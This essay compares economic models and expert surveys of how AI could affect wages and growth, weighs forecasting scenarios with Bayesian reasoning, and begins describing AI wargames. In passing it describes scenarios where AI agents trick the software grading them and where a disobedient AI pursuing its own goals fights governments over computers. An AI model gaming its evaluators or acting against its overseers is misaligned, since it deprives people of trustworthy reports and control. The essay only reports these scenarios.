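Wages depend on the supply of machines as much as on what the machines cost to make. While machines are scarce, their owners can charge nearly as much as a person earns, so wages fall only as fast as factories produce machines. The wage ceiling also leaves out the rest of the economy, where cheap machine work may raise demand for human workers. Including that effect requires a model of the whole economy.

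### Machines that help and machines that replace

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built such a model. He meant it to cover "uploads or AIs", as he wrote when he announced an early version, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). It starts from a standard production equation:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, with L = H + U

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour L consists of human workers H and machine workers U, which are intelligent enough to replace people. Each exponent measures how much output responds to its input, so 1 percent more labour raises output by α percent. Ordinary computers complement labour because they multiply its value, while machine workers substitute for human workers because the two are added together in L.

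Both kinds of machine cost P each, and P falls steadily. At first machine workers are too expensive to be worth buying, so U is zero and the wage is αY/H. It rises with output per person, as wages have done for most of the industrial era. Eventually P falls far enough for investors to buy machine workers, and they go on buying until the last one only just pays for itself:

w = (i + d) × P

Here i is the interest rate and d is the rate at which P falls. Both count because an owner has to cover the machine's loss in value as well as the interest. At 10 percent interest, with prices halving every two years, a machine worker that costs $100,000 has to earn about $45,000 a year. Two years later a new one has to earn only half as much, so the pay of any human who does the same work also falls by half.

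Growth speeds up because investors can now buy more labour. In Hanson's model, the growth rate of output is:

g_Y = (g_A + α × g_H + γ × d) / (1 − β − γ)

where g_A and g_H are the growth rates of technology and of the human population. When machines replace people, α drops to zero and its old value moves into γ. Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with technology improving by 1 percent a year, population growing by 1.5 percent and computer prices halving every two years (d = 0.347):

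before: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / 0.48 = 4.3 percent a year

after: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / 0.23 = 45 percent a year

The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Hanson calls these values conservative. Raising the exponents by a fifth cuts the doubling time to under six months, which is still much slower than the monthly doubling in *The Age of Em*. The paper also cites Hanson's earlier projection from historical trends that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, which has not happened.

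The abrupt switch suits ems. For gradual automation, Hanson ranks all jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers, and computers take over jobs in order, starting where that advantage is smallest. Wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices if the advantage has an upper limit, but they can keep rising if it has no limit and increases steeply enough along the ranking. The middle of the transition may be quick. Computers could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years if people's advantage is three times as large at the job three quarters of the way up the ranking as at the job one quarter of the way up, and if output per person grows very fast.

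Another version lets technology improve with experience, which includes part of the feedback hypothesis. Lowering α from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth is no longer possible. This sensitivity is a reason for caution about the model as much as about AI, because nobody can measure labour's exponent to the nearest hundredth, so a forecaster could get almost any growth rate out of this version.

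Customers may also want some services only from people. If such services keep α at 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months, and human wages rise along with output, even though machines do most of the work.

### Is there a hardest task?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) built their model around roughly the question of whether people's advantage has a limit. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide work into very small tasks and order them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs for each. Teaching economics, for example, includes preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces. In this model, new jobs only recombine old tasks, so displaced workers can't move into kinds of work that machines have yet to learn.

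Output combines all the tasks:

Y = A × [∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i)]^(σ/(σ−1))

y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i) if i < I, and y(i) = ℓ(i) if i ≥ I

The letter i stands for a task's complexity, y(i) for how much of the task gets done, and k(i) and ℓ(i) for the capital and labour that do it. Φ(i) is the share of tasks with complexity up to i, and A is productivity. The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is below one, so a shortage of any task limits how much the others can contribute. I is the frontier of automation, which rises exponentially at rate g. Machines can do every task below it and none above it.

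Firms spread the capital stock K over the automated tasks and the labour force L over the others. Labour stays scarce as long as each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour:

K/Φ(I) > L/(1 − Φ(I))

While this holds, the wage is:

w = A^((σ−1)/σ) × (Y/L)^(1/σ) × (1 − Φ(I))^(1/σ)

Automation raises output per worker, Y/L, which pushes the wage up. It also shrinks the share of tasks left to people, 1 − Φ(I), which pushes the wage down as workers crowd into the remaining tasks. When the condition fails, people and machines become interchangeable at the margin, and the wage drops to A, the return on a unit of capital. In one example with a fixed capital stock ten times the labour force and σ = 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent before machines can do 91 percent.

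More capital delays the drop, so wages depend on a race between automation and saving. If complexity has no upper limit and follows a Pareto distribution (one with a long tail of very complex tasks), the frontier takes a constant fraction λg of the remaining tasks each year, where λ measures how thin the tail is. Once automation is far advanced, capital can grow at the rate:

G = (A − ρ − δ)/η

where ρ is how impatient households are, δ is depreciation and η is how strongly they prefer steady consumption. Korinek and Suh's simulations use A = 0.5, ρ = 0.04, δ = 0.1, η = 2 and σ = 0.5, which makes G 18 percent a year. Wages then have three possible long-run paths:

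| Share of remaining tasks automated each year (λg) | Long-run wage growth | With these values |
|---|---|---|
| Up to (1 − σ)G, or 9 percent | λg/(1 − σ) | Twice the rate of automation |
| From 9 to 18 percent | (G − λg)/σ | Twice the gap between 18 percent and the rate of automation |
| Above 18 percent | None | The wage falls to A and stays there |

Workers therefore gain from faster automation up to 9 percent a year, at which point wages also grow by 18 percent. At 15 percent a year, wages grow by only 6 percent. Output still grows by 18 percent, so labour's share of it shrinks towards zero. (The paper's formal statement has the share going to one here, which contradicts its own growth rates.)

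The four simulated scenarios differ in their assumptions about tasks. Korinek and Suh took the 5-year and 20-year figures from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

| Scenario | Tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No upper limit; machines take 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year | Rise with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Upper limit; machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
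| Aggressive AGI | Upper limit; machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks go quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

The starting values imply a wage of about 1.40, so a collapse to A = 0.5 cuts it by 64 percent. In both AGI scenarios, output then grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay flat. That growth rate comes from the formula for G, so it is only as reliable as the value of A. With A = 0.3, G would be 8 percent.

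Ems (emulated human brains) fit the AGI scenarios, since they could do any human mental task. Accumulated software could follow any of the four paths, depending on the tail of the task-difficulty distribution.

In Hanson's model, wages keep falling after machines take over, but in Korinek and Suh's they stop falling at A. The results differ because Hanson assumes that machine workers get cheaper every year, whereas Korinek and Suh assume that a unit of capital always costs one unit of output and does one unit of work. Predicting whether wages would fall to subsistence, as Hanson's verbal argument about ems suggests, therefore requires a forecast of hardware prices more than a theory of intelligence.

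### Adding research and scarce land

To model feedback, Korinek and Suh let machines do research tasks too, so that A rises. With σ set to 1 for simplicity, growth accelerates without limit once:

Γ / ((1 − Φ)(1 − θ)) > 1

Machines can do a share Γ of research tasks and a share Φ of production tasks. The parameter θ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make them harder. If machines do half of all research and θ = 0, the explosion starts once they also do more than half of production. If θ = −4, which means discoveries get much harder as knowledge grows, they have to do more than 90 percent. Diminishing returns therefore raise the threshold for an explosion but don't rule one out. Wages also take off, because they never fall below A.

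Scarce resources have the opposite effect. If a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour loses its scarcity after about 25. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to operate in reality but didn't combine them in one model. Long-run wage forecasts therefore range from zero growth to infinity, depending on which extension the model includes.

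### Asking experts to take the AI as given

Experts can consider factors that are hard to put in an equation. In October 2024, the Threshold 2030 conference brought 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters to Boston for two days. *Conference Report* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) describes the three scenarios for AI in 2030 that the organisers gave them: better chatbots that still wait for instructions, systems that beat people at 95 percent of well-defined tasks, and systems that beat people at all mental work. Participants wrote accounts of each scenario and drew diagrams of causes and effects. For the most capable AI, some accounts described unemployment at 40 percent and governments paying everyone a basic income.

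The same people's numerical forecasts for 2030 were modest, with 9 percent fewer programmers, 6 percent more physicians and a stable share of income for labour. The organisers had asked them to base these forecasts on their own expectations about AI, without assuming a scenario. The forecasts may differ from the participants' stories because they thought the most capable AI was unlikely by 2030, or because they didn't believe their own stories. The design can't distinguish between these explanations.

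For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI professionals from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents first forecast the American economy without any conditions, then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly firms would adopt it.

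The median forecasts for 2050 were:

| | Recent value | Economists, slow | Economists, rapid | AI professionals, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in labour productivity | 1.9% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59.2% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 52.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $91,864 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

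Karger and colleagues attribute roughly ten million lost jobs by 2050 to rapid AI progress. Unemployment hardly changes, because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. Economists forecast GDP growth of 3.5 percent a year in the rapid scenario, up from 2.4 percent in 2025, while AI professionals forecast 5.3 percent.

These are small numbers for a world in which machines beat people at most tasks. In Korinek and Suh's long-run formula, growth of 3.5 percent corresponds to automating less than 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year. The economists based their forecasts mainly on slow diffusion, but also cited ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips. The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges for the rapid scenario and found about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults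 would be in the labour force by 2050.

The survey can also separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics. According to the institute, in a thread that Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes, only 5.2 percent of the variance lies between scenarios. A rough calculation for GDP growth to 2030 shows how the figure can be so low. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and expected growth of 3.3 percent in it, against 2.5 percent overall, so the other scenarios must average about 2.4 percent. If we treat medians as averages:

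variance between scenarios = 0.14 × 0.86 × (3.3 − 2.37)² ≈ 0.10

The economists' pooled forecasts range from 0.7 percent at the 10th percentile to 4.6 percent at the 90th. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, their total variance is about 2.2, and the scenarios account for about 5 percent of that.

Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mostly about what capable AI would do to the economy. This is convincing for 2030 but less so for 2050, because the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 and leave the following twenty years open. Two economists who both assume slow progress to 2030 may expect very different AI capabilities in 2050, and Karger and colleagues count this difference as a disagreement about economics.

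### A model that stops in 2030

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic's research institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which uses a more detailed model than Korinek's earlier work. The model follows the American economy only to 2030 and lets AI affect only mental work. Displaced office workers need time to find jobs elsewhere, and new tasks for people can appear. The paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios.

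In the modest scenario, output in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, and in the substantial scenario it is 8.3 percent higher. In the extreme scenario, it is 32 percent higher and growing by 15 percent a year. AI does almost half of today's mental work in that scenario, and nearly one in five workers in mental occupations is unemployed. Wages in those occupations are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while wages in other occupations, such as construction, are 34 percent higher. Models with a single wage leave out this split, which depends on robots not improving quickly. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do. When they fed the median answers into the model, the results were close to the substantial scenario.

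In Korinek and colleagues' model, feedback from AI research adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030 in every scenario, because research still needs physical work that AI can't do. They call their estimate a likely lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. This small effect doesn't refute the feedback hypothesis, because the model's equations can't produce an explosion with any inputs.

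### Who owns the machines?

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. As Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) points out, workers together then earn about what they would have earned without AI:

1.32 × 0.45 = 0.594, against 0.60 without AI

Income from capital rises from 0.40 to 0.73, so the owners of capital receive all of the gain. How people live depends greatly on who those owners are, but the equations don't include this. Korinek and Suh's 2024 model has one representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so when wages collapse it lives on its investments. In Hanson's model, humans get richer if they keep a constant share of capital, but he doesn't explain how they would keep it.

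Concentrated ownership could also change the wage results. The ceiling on wages falls with the cost of machines only if the machines' owners compete. If one company controlled every machine worker, as could happen after an intelligence explosion, it might spend $10 an hour to run one and charge $90. A lawyer could then still earn $90 an hour, and the company would keep most of the savings that competition would have passed on to clients.

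Governments play little part in these models. Korinek and Suh do consider a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their baseline AGI scenario, it intervenes after about year 14 and wages keep rising, but the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have. They don't ask whether voters would accept that loss, or whether a country could sustain it while its rivals automated at full speed. Korinek and colleagues' 2026 paper lists politics and catastrophic risks among its omissions.

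Surveys can pick up some of this. In Karger and colleagues' study, 57 percent of the public supported a federal job guarantee but only 14 percent of economists did, and some respondents thought rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable. A forecast that includes such guesses about politics is more complete than a model's, but it is harder to check, because readers can't separate the technology's contribution to the 3.5 percent from the effect of what the economist expects Congress to do.

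None of the models includes a war, a theft of model weights or an AI that pursues its own goals. They treat AI as capital, which does what its owner wants and earns its owner a return. They therefore omit much of the politics of the em world and the software world, and most of what happens in a world like that of *AI 2027*, in which two governments and a disobedient AI fight over the computers.

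## How can evidence tell the hypotheses apart?

Economic models take an AI hypothesis as given and derive wages and growth from it, so we can't use them to tell which hypothesis is true. To find out, we need a list of rival hypotheses, a probability for each, and observations that are much more likely under some hypotheses than others. The list matters as much as the observations, because evidence can only shift probability between the hypotheses on it.

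### Drawing up the list

The arithmetic works only if exactly one entry on the list is true. *60+ Possible Futures*, an online list, asks readers to assign a probability to each entry, but many entries overlap. "Slow take-off AI" is about speed and "Democratic AI" is about who decides, so both could happen. A reader who gave three compatible entries 40 percent each would reach a total of 120 percent without necessarily being wrong about any of them.

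*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, instead places its five scenarios on two axes, how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. In The Plateau, developers run out of good training text, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. In Big AI, a handful of American companies control the best models. In Take-off, self-improving AI drives very rapid progress. The other two scenarios are Diplomacy and Arms Race. The team built the scenarios from yes-or-no questions and offers the axes only as a rough guide, calling the two dimensions "not precisely defined".

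Neither axis concerns how the AI works. Each corner of the diagram has room for more than one mechanism, as these illustrations show:

| | Few developers | Many developers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | One firm owns every scanned researcher, or one laboratory's AI keeps rebuilding itself | Many em clans compete, or several laboratories automate their research at once |
| Slow progress | One company sells the tools that everybody uses, or one trained model that does most jobs | Many companies sell separate tools, or many similar trained models |

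Evidence that progress is fast and concentrated would not show whether the researchers were copied people or trained networks.

Answering the questions behind the scenarios wouldn't identify the mechanism either. The centre counts AI research as automated when AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold, which a team of ems could also do. Some of the other questions, such as whether developers can find five times as much good text, already assume trained models.

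The rules the centre used to cut down its 512 combinations also affect what the set can show. One rule excludes an arms race without automated research. Another excludes unsolved alignment without automated research, on the grounds that alignment is less critical in such a world. Together they remove 192 of the 256 combinations without automated research. Taken literally, the remaining 64 all have alignment solved, though the team presumably meant only that it stops mattering. A further rule excludes combinations without a treaty in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of China's. This wrongly excludes the case where a Chinese developer has a year's lead, which fits both definitions.

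The centre considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it. This is reasonable for policymakers who want to prepare for several futures, but readers who want to learn from events have to supply their own probabilities.

### A button that generates futures

Five years before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo tried nearly the opposite approach at AI Impacts. His *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020) listed more than forty things that might happen before advanced AI arrives, from a glut of cheap energy to accurate brain scanning. He and his colleague Asya Bergal added a button that generates a random future from the probabilities a reader enters for each item. Forty yes-or-no items already allow about a trillion futures, far more than any team could write up.

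Kokotajlo thought this method was less biased than ordinary scenario writing, in which authors choose a feature they care about and then invent a past that leads up to it. He also doubted that people can imagine a random future that matches their own probabilities. When the button gave him futures that seemed too crazy, he concluded that his probabilities were too high. He spent only a few seconds on each of the preset values and told readers not to take them seriously.

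The main weakness is that the button ignores correlations. Emulation needs brain scans, cell models and cheap computing. Suppose a reader gives these chances of 20, 20 and 50 percent. The button treats them as independent and produces all three in 2 percent of futures:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02

But good scans would attract money and give researchers something to test cell models against. If cell models have an 80 percent chance once the scans exist, the three come together four times as often:

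0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08

As a partial remedy, Kokotajlo suggested that the reader enter probabilities for only the next five years, press the button, revise the probabilities in light of the result, and repeat. Scans in one period can then raise the chance of cell models in the next. The correlations depend on the reader's revisions, which may be no more reliable than a novelist's sense of what should happen next.

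The generator is good at producing surprises, and the axes make outcomes easy to compare. But to test ideas about how AI will work, the list should distinguish between mechanisms and treat speed and concentration as predictions of each one.

### Where do today's models belong?

Hanson's 2015 list distinguishes three mechanisms for reaching human-level AI: emulated brains, accumulated software and a breakthrough in mind design. In the proposal that George Mason University filed, he introduced them as examples and did not claim the list was complete. The most prominent AI systems of 2026 are large networks that companies train mainly on human text, and none of the three describes them well.

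Like ems, these networks reproduce a great deal of human detail, including grammar, manners and legal habits, without anyone having to understand it. But they learn it from what people wrote, not from anyone's brain, and they aren't copies of any particular person.

Like accumulated software, large language models earn money despite being below human level, and they improve with every release. However, a single network can translate, draft contracts and write code. Hanson expects an improvement to any one part of a mind to help the whole only a little. According to conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), this was his main reason for doubting that a few more innovations would produce human-level AI. Training a larger network on more text tends to improve many abilities at once, which is hard to reconcile with his expectation.

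Most of the networks also share one design, the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. The design alone did not produce human-level AI, though it looks like a breakthrough. Much of the improvement since then has come from years of adding data and computing power and improving training methods.

A bet between Hanson and Joshua Fox shows how much the result of a test can depend on definitions. They will settle it when human-level machine intelligences first control more computing power than ordinary humans do. Hanson wins if most of that power belongs to AI based on emulations, and Fox wins otherwise. The stake, at even odds, is whatever $3,000 in a stock-index fund has become by then. To decide what counts as an emulation, they set up a spectrum from the specific cell connections of one human brain to the general algorithms in AI journals, and the judge decides which end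 the AI is nearer. Text-trained networks are clearly nearer the algorithms in journals, so Fox would win if they controlled most of the computing power.

But Hanson's reason for taking the bet fits them rather well. He argued that the world economy has adapted to countless details of human minds, so new minds that inherit those details will beat minds that have to reinvent them. Training on text turned out to be an easy way to inherit many of those details, so Hanson could lose the bet even if his argument is largely right.

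### Putting numbers on an observation

Bayes' rule says how far an observation E should change the probability of a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability before the observation. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the chance of seeing E if H is true. P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over the whole list. A discriminating observation is one whose likelihoods differ greatly between hypotheses. (Intelligence analysts make a similar comparison without the formula, in a table they call an analysis of competing hypotheses.)

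Suppose that AI below human level starts to earn very large sums. Partial emulations should earn little, accumulated tools should earn a lot, and a single breakthrough might come with or without earnings beforehand. The priors and likelihoods here are illustrative:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of large earnings | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
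| Accumulated tools | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Single breakthrough | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The third column of numbers adds up to 0.42, and dividing each product by this total gives the posterior, the probability after the observation. Accumulated tools and emulation start out equally likely, but after the observation accumulated tools is eight times as likely as emulation.

This update is probably too strong. The likelihood of 0.1 assumes that under the emulation hypothesis only partial emulations could earn the money. Hanson expects ordinary software to keep taking over jobs until emulations arrive, so software could earn a lot even if emulation reaches human level first. If we raise that likelihood to 0.5, the posterior probability is 0.55 for tools and 0.34 for emulation.

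It's also easy to count the same evidence twice. High revenue and many paying customers are nearly the same fact. Someone who treated them as independent and applied the same likelihoods again would raise the probability of the accumulated tools hypothesis to 0.92.

Leaving out a hypothesis distorts the comparison at least as much. Suppose we take a quarter of each prior and give the total, 0.25, to a fourth hypothesis, that human-level AI comes from general networks trained on human text. If large earnings are as likely under this hypothesis as under accumulated tools, the probability of accumulated tools rises to only 0.47, and that of the fourth hypothesis rises to 0.39. So most of the apparent support for accumulated tools came from omitting their closest rival.

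Likelihoods are also hard to choose fairly after the event, when large earnings seem to have been obvious all along. Hanson once bet that OpenAI's GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. The forecasting site Metaculus (2020) opened a question on the bet and later resolved it against him. Losing a bet about one company's models doesn't count against accumulated software in general. But Hanson had himself proposed studying AI that earns well below human level. If he was willing to bet against such earnings from language models, a likelihood of 0.8 may partly reflect hindsight.

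### How near is brain emulation?

Emulation still lacks the technologies it needs. The online explainer *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Anders Sandberg's median estimate of when they will exist as 2064. When Kokotajlo made his list in 2020, biologists had mapped every connection between the roughly 300 neurons of *C. elegans*, but nobody could accurately simulate the worm. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and the worm shows that a wiring diagram isn't enough to predict what a brain does.

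Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* presents emulation as a scientific tool that might let researchers run some experiments digitally before trying them in living brains. If accurate models of parts of a brain prove valuable in mental health research, partial emulations could earn money after all. Emulation would then arrive less suddenly than Hanson expects, and people would see it coming.

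Forecasters think brain emulation is very unlikely to produce the first human-level AI. The Metaculus question *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* is about whether a working emulation of a human, based on directly simulating the brain's connections, will come before any other digital intelligence that matches most core human abilities. In October 2025, its 434 forecasters put the chance at 1 percent. Hanson has a second bet on the subject, with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. In October 2024, 71 forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question about that bet gave Hanson a 3 percent chance of winning.

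The forecasters behind the 1 percent can ignore every future in which neither kind of AI exists by 2060, because Metaculus will then resolve the question as ambiguous. Those are some of the futures in which emulation has the best chance. The median date on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) is November 2073, well past the cut-off.

Hanson's later claim doesn't require ems to come first. They only have to become cheap while other software has still left them enough work. Here, too, the forecasts look bad for him. The median on Metaculus' *When will the US labor force participation rate fall below 10%?* is March 2072, 20 months before the first emulation. Forecasters also expect an hour of that emulation's subjective time to cost $7,620. If the cost halves every two years, it reaches $30 about 16 years later:

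2 × log₂(7,620 / 30) ≈ 16 years

By then it would be 2089, and nearly all Americans would have left the labour force. Chaining medians from separate and fairly small groups is crude, and all three forecasts have very wide ranges. Still, anyone who gives emulation the illustrative prior of 0.4 should have a good reason for disagreeing so strongly with the forecasters.

### Money, customers and competitors

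AI below human level already brings in large revenues. A commenter on the forum thread *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* gave Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) as $1 billion in January 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source, that the run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. According to another comment in the thread, Anthropic and OpenAI lose money on what they sell. That would matter to investors, but what customers are willing to pay still shows that they value AI below human level highly.

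This is strong evidence against any view that AI is worth little until it is complete. It favours accumulated tools over a single sudden breakthrough, but it doesn't distinguish accumulated tools from general text-trained networks, which earned most of the money.

Adoption is harder to interpret. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology, Hanson accepts that millions of people pay about $10 a month for language models. But he expects it to take decades for AI to noticeably change economic growth or the share of people who work, as it did for steam, electricity and personal computers. He recommends watching those two statistics, along with the job features that predict automation. They are sensible measures of impact but poor early tests of whether the AI consists of separate tools or one general network. If firms need decades to reorganise, growth will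 look ordinary for years in either case.

On concentration, the evidence so far suggests a few leaders and no clear winner. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, recorded best scores on its standard setup of 0.5 percent around the benchmark's release in March 2026, 30 percent in July and 63 percent in September. Anthropic's models achieved the first two scores and OpenAI's the third. The leader changed within months, whereas the Centre for Future Generations requires a clear front-runner to have a year's lead. The forum thread also mentions downward pressure on prices, which we should see if rivals can match each other's products. However, one benchmark is a narrow measure, and companies may keep their best models private.

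The same scores count against The Plateau, a scenario in which progress has levelled off by late 2026. It was right that coding agents would become routine for software teams by the middle of the year, so it was wrong more about the limits of AI than about its uses.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The feedback hypothesis depends most on this question, and much of the evidence comes from the laboratories. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to make the ratings.

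Even if the figure is right, it is a share of work and not a measured speed-up. If AI instantly does a share a of the work that used to take people's time, the earlier formula for the research multiplier sets a limit:

research multiplier ≤ 1 / (1 − a)

With a = 0.26, research goes at most 1.35 times as fast. The Centre for Future Generations' threshold for automated research is a threefold speed-up, which requires a ≥ 2/3. Anthropic's figure is therefore compatible with a modest effect on the pace of progress. Its rise from under 1 percent in six months is more striking than its level, but much of the rise could reflect changes in how people assign tasks.

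A better test would be to give similar research problems to teams with and without AI and compare how long they take. Outsiders would have to run or at least check the test, because a company that sells AI has a stake in the result.

### What would separate *AI 2027* from *AI as Normal Technology*?

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) describes what six people, including writers of both forecasts, agree on. Some of them had looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop in July 2025 and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, wrote the first draft.

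*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Its contributors all think that AI will be a normal technology until then, but that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. They also think it probably won't arrive before 2029, though the contributors from *AI 2027* accept this "only barely". At the time, Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035. Both groups also agree on many policies, including independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and keeping AI away from control of critical systems.

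The statement in Asterisk, an online magazine, also shows where they still differ:

| Question | *AI 2027* authors | *AI as Normal Technology* authors |
|---|---|---|
| What happens once AI automates AI research? | Progress speeds up dramatically | Outside limits, such as a lack of real-world data, hold it back |
| Can a laboratory build strong AGI on its own? | Current developments point that way | No, it takes feedback from use in the world |
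| What do benchmarks reveal about real jobs? | Some are important evidence about automating AI research | Much less; people will do many jobs better than AI for at least 50 years |
| When will AI stop failing at simple errands? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the disagreement about research the biggest, and predicts that a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

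Because the two sides expect similar things in the near future, many impressive events do little to tell them apart. Both thought AI might beat the best people on ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028, so the rapid rise in AI's scores multiplies the odds by a number close to one. Both also thought AI might still fail to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029, so a botched booking doesn't favor either side.

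Evidence can also count against both sides. Both expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Whether this counts as independent discovery depends on how much people did to choose the problems and guide the work. If it does count, both sides were too cautious, though *AI 2027* came closer to predicting it.

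A reader of the statement proposed a harder case. Suppose AI does 60 to 70 percent of the tasks in AI research by 2027, while people still supply the creative ideas. By the formula above, research would go at most 2.5 to 3.3 times as fast, which is noticeable but far below the multiplier of 50 in *AI 2027*. The two sides would then disagree about whether AI will soon do the remaining 30 to 40 percent too, and we would learn more about that from another year of measurements than from the level already reached.

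Some people have chosen economic growth as their test. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American output per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person, so the bet is worth taking for them if they put the chance above 20 percent:

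60,000 / (60,000 + 240,000) = 0.2

A win for MacAskill's side would be strong evidence against the view that AI is a slow, normal technology, but it wouldn't show whether self-improving AI or cheap ems caused the boom. A loss would be weaker evidence, because economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year even with rapid AI progress.

Evidence from economic growth would also arrive late. If *AI 2027* is right, research speeds up inside a few companies well before economic output does, and outsiders may not see it. All six signatories consider a secret acceleration dangerous. They want companies to quickly publish their latest capability trends, safety incidents and test results, and they said they were working together on measures that would distinguish their two futures in advance.

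## What is learned by playing a scenario as a game?

*AI 2027* scripts the Oversight Committee's vote on Agent-4 both ways. In a game, players would cast those votes, and nobody would know the result beforehand. Games can therefore provide some evidence of how people would react if a given kind of AI existed, which benchmark scores and economic models can't.

### How an AI wargame runs

The players split into teams that represent governments and companies. Each team has its own goals, money, researchers and military or cyber strength. A turn usually covers a year or two. The teams negotiate, then each decides, secretly if it likes, what to do and where to invest. The umpire works out how the decisions affect one another, often with dice, and tells each team only what it could plausibly know.

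Suppose the Alphabet team puts most of its researchers into a secret project, and the Chinese government team uses its turn to hack Alphabet. If the dice roll succeeds, the umpire gives the research to the Chinese players and tells Alphabet's players nothing. Two turns later, Alphabet may refuse a treaty because its players think they are far ahead. The players really don't know about the theft, whereas a desk analyst would know about it and have to keep remembering that Alphabet doesn't.

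### From free-form role-play to *Intelligence Rising*

The game *Intelligence Rising* began as role-play with hardly any rules. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe two years of development and more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants. In the free-form version, players chose their own roles and could try anything. To keep play realistic but not too cautious, the designers suggested that about one action in ten should be one the player thought only 10 percent likely.

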